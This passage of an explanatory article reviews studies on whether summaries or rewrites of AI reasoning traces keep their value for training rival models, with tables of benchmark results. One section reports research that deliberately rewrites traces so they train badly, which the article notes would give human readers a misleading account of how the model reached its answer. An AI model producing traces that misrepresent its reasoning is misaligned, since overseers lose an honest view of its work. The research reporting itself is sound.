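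If this result holds more widely, a provider can make its product both easier to read and less useful to copy by replacing raw traces with summaries. But the date questions usually depend on one or two facts, and none of the student models was large. The readers also had no error to track down. A developer with a wrong invoice total might willingly read a tiring trace if it contained the misread date.

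### How much training value survives shortening

*Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) tested how much training value a summary keeps, using about 283,000 correct traces from each of two teachers. Two other models, told to keep the essential steps and key insights, shortened the traces to 8.6–21% of their original length. The table shows the results for one student, Qwen3.5-9B, trained on traces from the larger teacher with the lighter of two training methods.

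| What the student trained on | Training tokens | Maths | All subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full traces | 635 million | 94.3% | 86.2% |
| Summaries at 14% of the length | 102 million | 90.4% | 83.0% |
| Summaries at 9% of the length | 74 million | 88.9% | 81.5% |
| The start of each full trace, cut to the length of the shorter summary | 74 million | 61.2% | 82.6% |
| Answers only | 24 million | 31.9% | 78.1% |

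In maths, training on full traces raised scores 62.4 points above training on answers alone, and training on the shorter summaries achieved 57 points of that gain, or 91%. These summaries average 613 characters, or roughly 100 English words, so a short summary can be very good training data. Traces cut off at the same length worked much less well in maths, presumably because the opening of a trace often doesn't reach the steps that matter.

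Across all subjects, the advantage was much smaller, and the shorter summaries kept only about 42% of it. Students trained on full traces still scored 2 to 8 points higher overall than those trained on the better of the two summaries, in all 14 combinations of teacher, student and training method.

Another model compared the larger teacher's traces with their summaries and judged about 98% of the summaries faithful. But Griot and colleagues wrote their instructions to produce good training data. A provider could tell its summarizer to leave out the steps they kept, so we can't infer from these figures how much a rival would gain from OpenAI's or Anthropic's summaries.

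A summary's value also depends on the student model. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Key Factors for Distilling Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that stronger students benefit from finer detail, while weaker ones do better with simpler reasoning. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites similar findings for small students and long solutions. In Griot's study, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters did better at maths after training on the larger teacher's summaries than on its full traces. Training on the full traces taught the model to write at such length that it often hit the output limit before reaching an answer. Withholding detail may therefore hinder a rival with a large, capable student more than one with a small student.

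*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) shows that others can still copy much of a model's reasoning ability when its provider withholds the trace and reveals only answers and summaries.

### What a model can use without training

*RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* gives separate evidence of what traces contain. The researchers built a library of traces that an older Gemini model had written for 59,000 problems. When another model received a new problem, a search program added three related items from the library to the model's prompt. The table shows scores on 60 competition maths problems.

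| Added to the prompt | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.7% | 78.3% | 53.3% |
| Final outputs | 81.7% | 83.3% | 68.3% |
| Whole traces | 86.7% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Passages from traces | 91.7% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Best type of shortened trace | 93.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

Passages of up to 512 tokens from the traces helped all three models more than final outputs did. Both came from the same related problems, so the extra benefit must have come from the working. Whole traces helped less reliably, and GPT-OSS-120B did worse with them than with nothing added. A five-point difference on this test is only three problems, and the advantage over final outputs was smaller or absent in other subjects. On programming problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher with final outputs (56.4%) than with passages from traces (48.0%).

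Two of the three models did best with the shortened traces, which is a problem for a provider that hopes a summary will be useless to other models. A model working on one problem may do better with only the useful part of a trace, even if a student model would gain more from training on all of it.

### Rewriting a trace so that it trains badly

Some researchers have tried to keep the detail and remove the training value. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, started from the fact that a student learns most from tokens it predicts badly. If the student gives the correct token probability $p_y$, and $p_i$ is the probability it gives each possible token, the squared size of the training signal is

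$$\sum_i p_i^2 + 1 - 2p_y$$

At $p_y = 0.99$ this is at most 0.0002, but at $p_y = 0.05$ it is at least 0.9. Words like "Hmm" and "Wait" are among the badly predicted tokens, so they have a large effect on training, though a reader hardly needs them. The researchers had a model remove this self-talk and move each intermediate conclusion ahead of its working. People are used to that order from maths textbooks, but a student model that copies it has to produce each conclusion before working it out.

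A student model with 32 billion parameters scored 46.9% on a maths competition after training on the rewritten traces, compared with 54.2% after training on the originals. The corresponding scores for a 14-billion-parameter student were 25.8% and 43.8%. In a survey of 31 people, most judged the rewrites about as informative as the originals, and respondents clearly preferred the rewrites to summaries.

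This survey doesn't contradict the one in *Interpretable Traces*, because Ding and colleagues asked which text was more informative, while *Interpretable Traces* asked mainly how easy a text was to follow. A summary can be easy to follow but uninformative. Ding and colleagues didn't train a student on the summaries, so their results can't show whether the rewrites protect a model as well as summaries do. The larger student's score suggests that a rival would still gain a lot from training on the rewrites.

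Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, went further and had a model rewrite traces to make them bad training data. Student models trained on their best version scored below 20% on two sets of maths problems. The teacher's answers became more accurate, because the rewriting model corrected some of its mistakes. The rewriting reduced the performance of stronger students more, which Ma and colleagues take as a sign that they were learning corrupted patterns of reasoning. If so, a person reading a rewritten trace would also get a misleading account of how the model reached its answer, even though the answer was correct.

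Other methods interfere with the trace as the teacher writes it. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) finds that one of them could produce mixed languages and malformed fragments. It notes that such text is harder to imitate but also less useful to legitimate users. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for the same reason. Both papers propose cleaner alternatives.

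### The curve nobody has measured

A provider can choose which details of a trace to show, and a detail that is very useful to a reader may be of little use to a rival, or the reverse. One sentence saying that the model read 03/04 as 4 March would solve the developer's invoice problem but teach a student model almost nothing. Several pages of rejected cipher rules would be tedious for most readers but could show a student model how to search.

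No published study appears to measure how a summary's value to readers and its value for training both change as it becomes more detailed. Griot and colleagues come closest on training, but they tested no human readers. *Interpretable Traces* covers both, but its four texts differ in kind as well as length, so they don't form a scale of detail.

A provider could use its own traces to measure how summary length affects both readers and student models. It would summarize the same traces at several lengths, train a student on each set, and give readers a task with a right answer, such as finding a date the model misread. If readers stopped improving at 200 words while students kept gaining from longer summaries, the provider would have a good reason to stop at 200. But if readers could find the date only in summaries long enough to train a strong student, changing the length wouldn't help, and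 the provider would have to choose which details to include.
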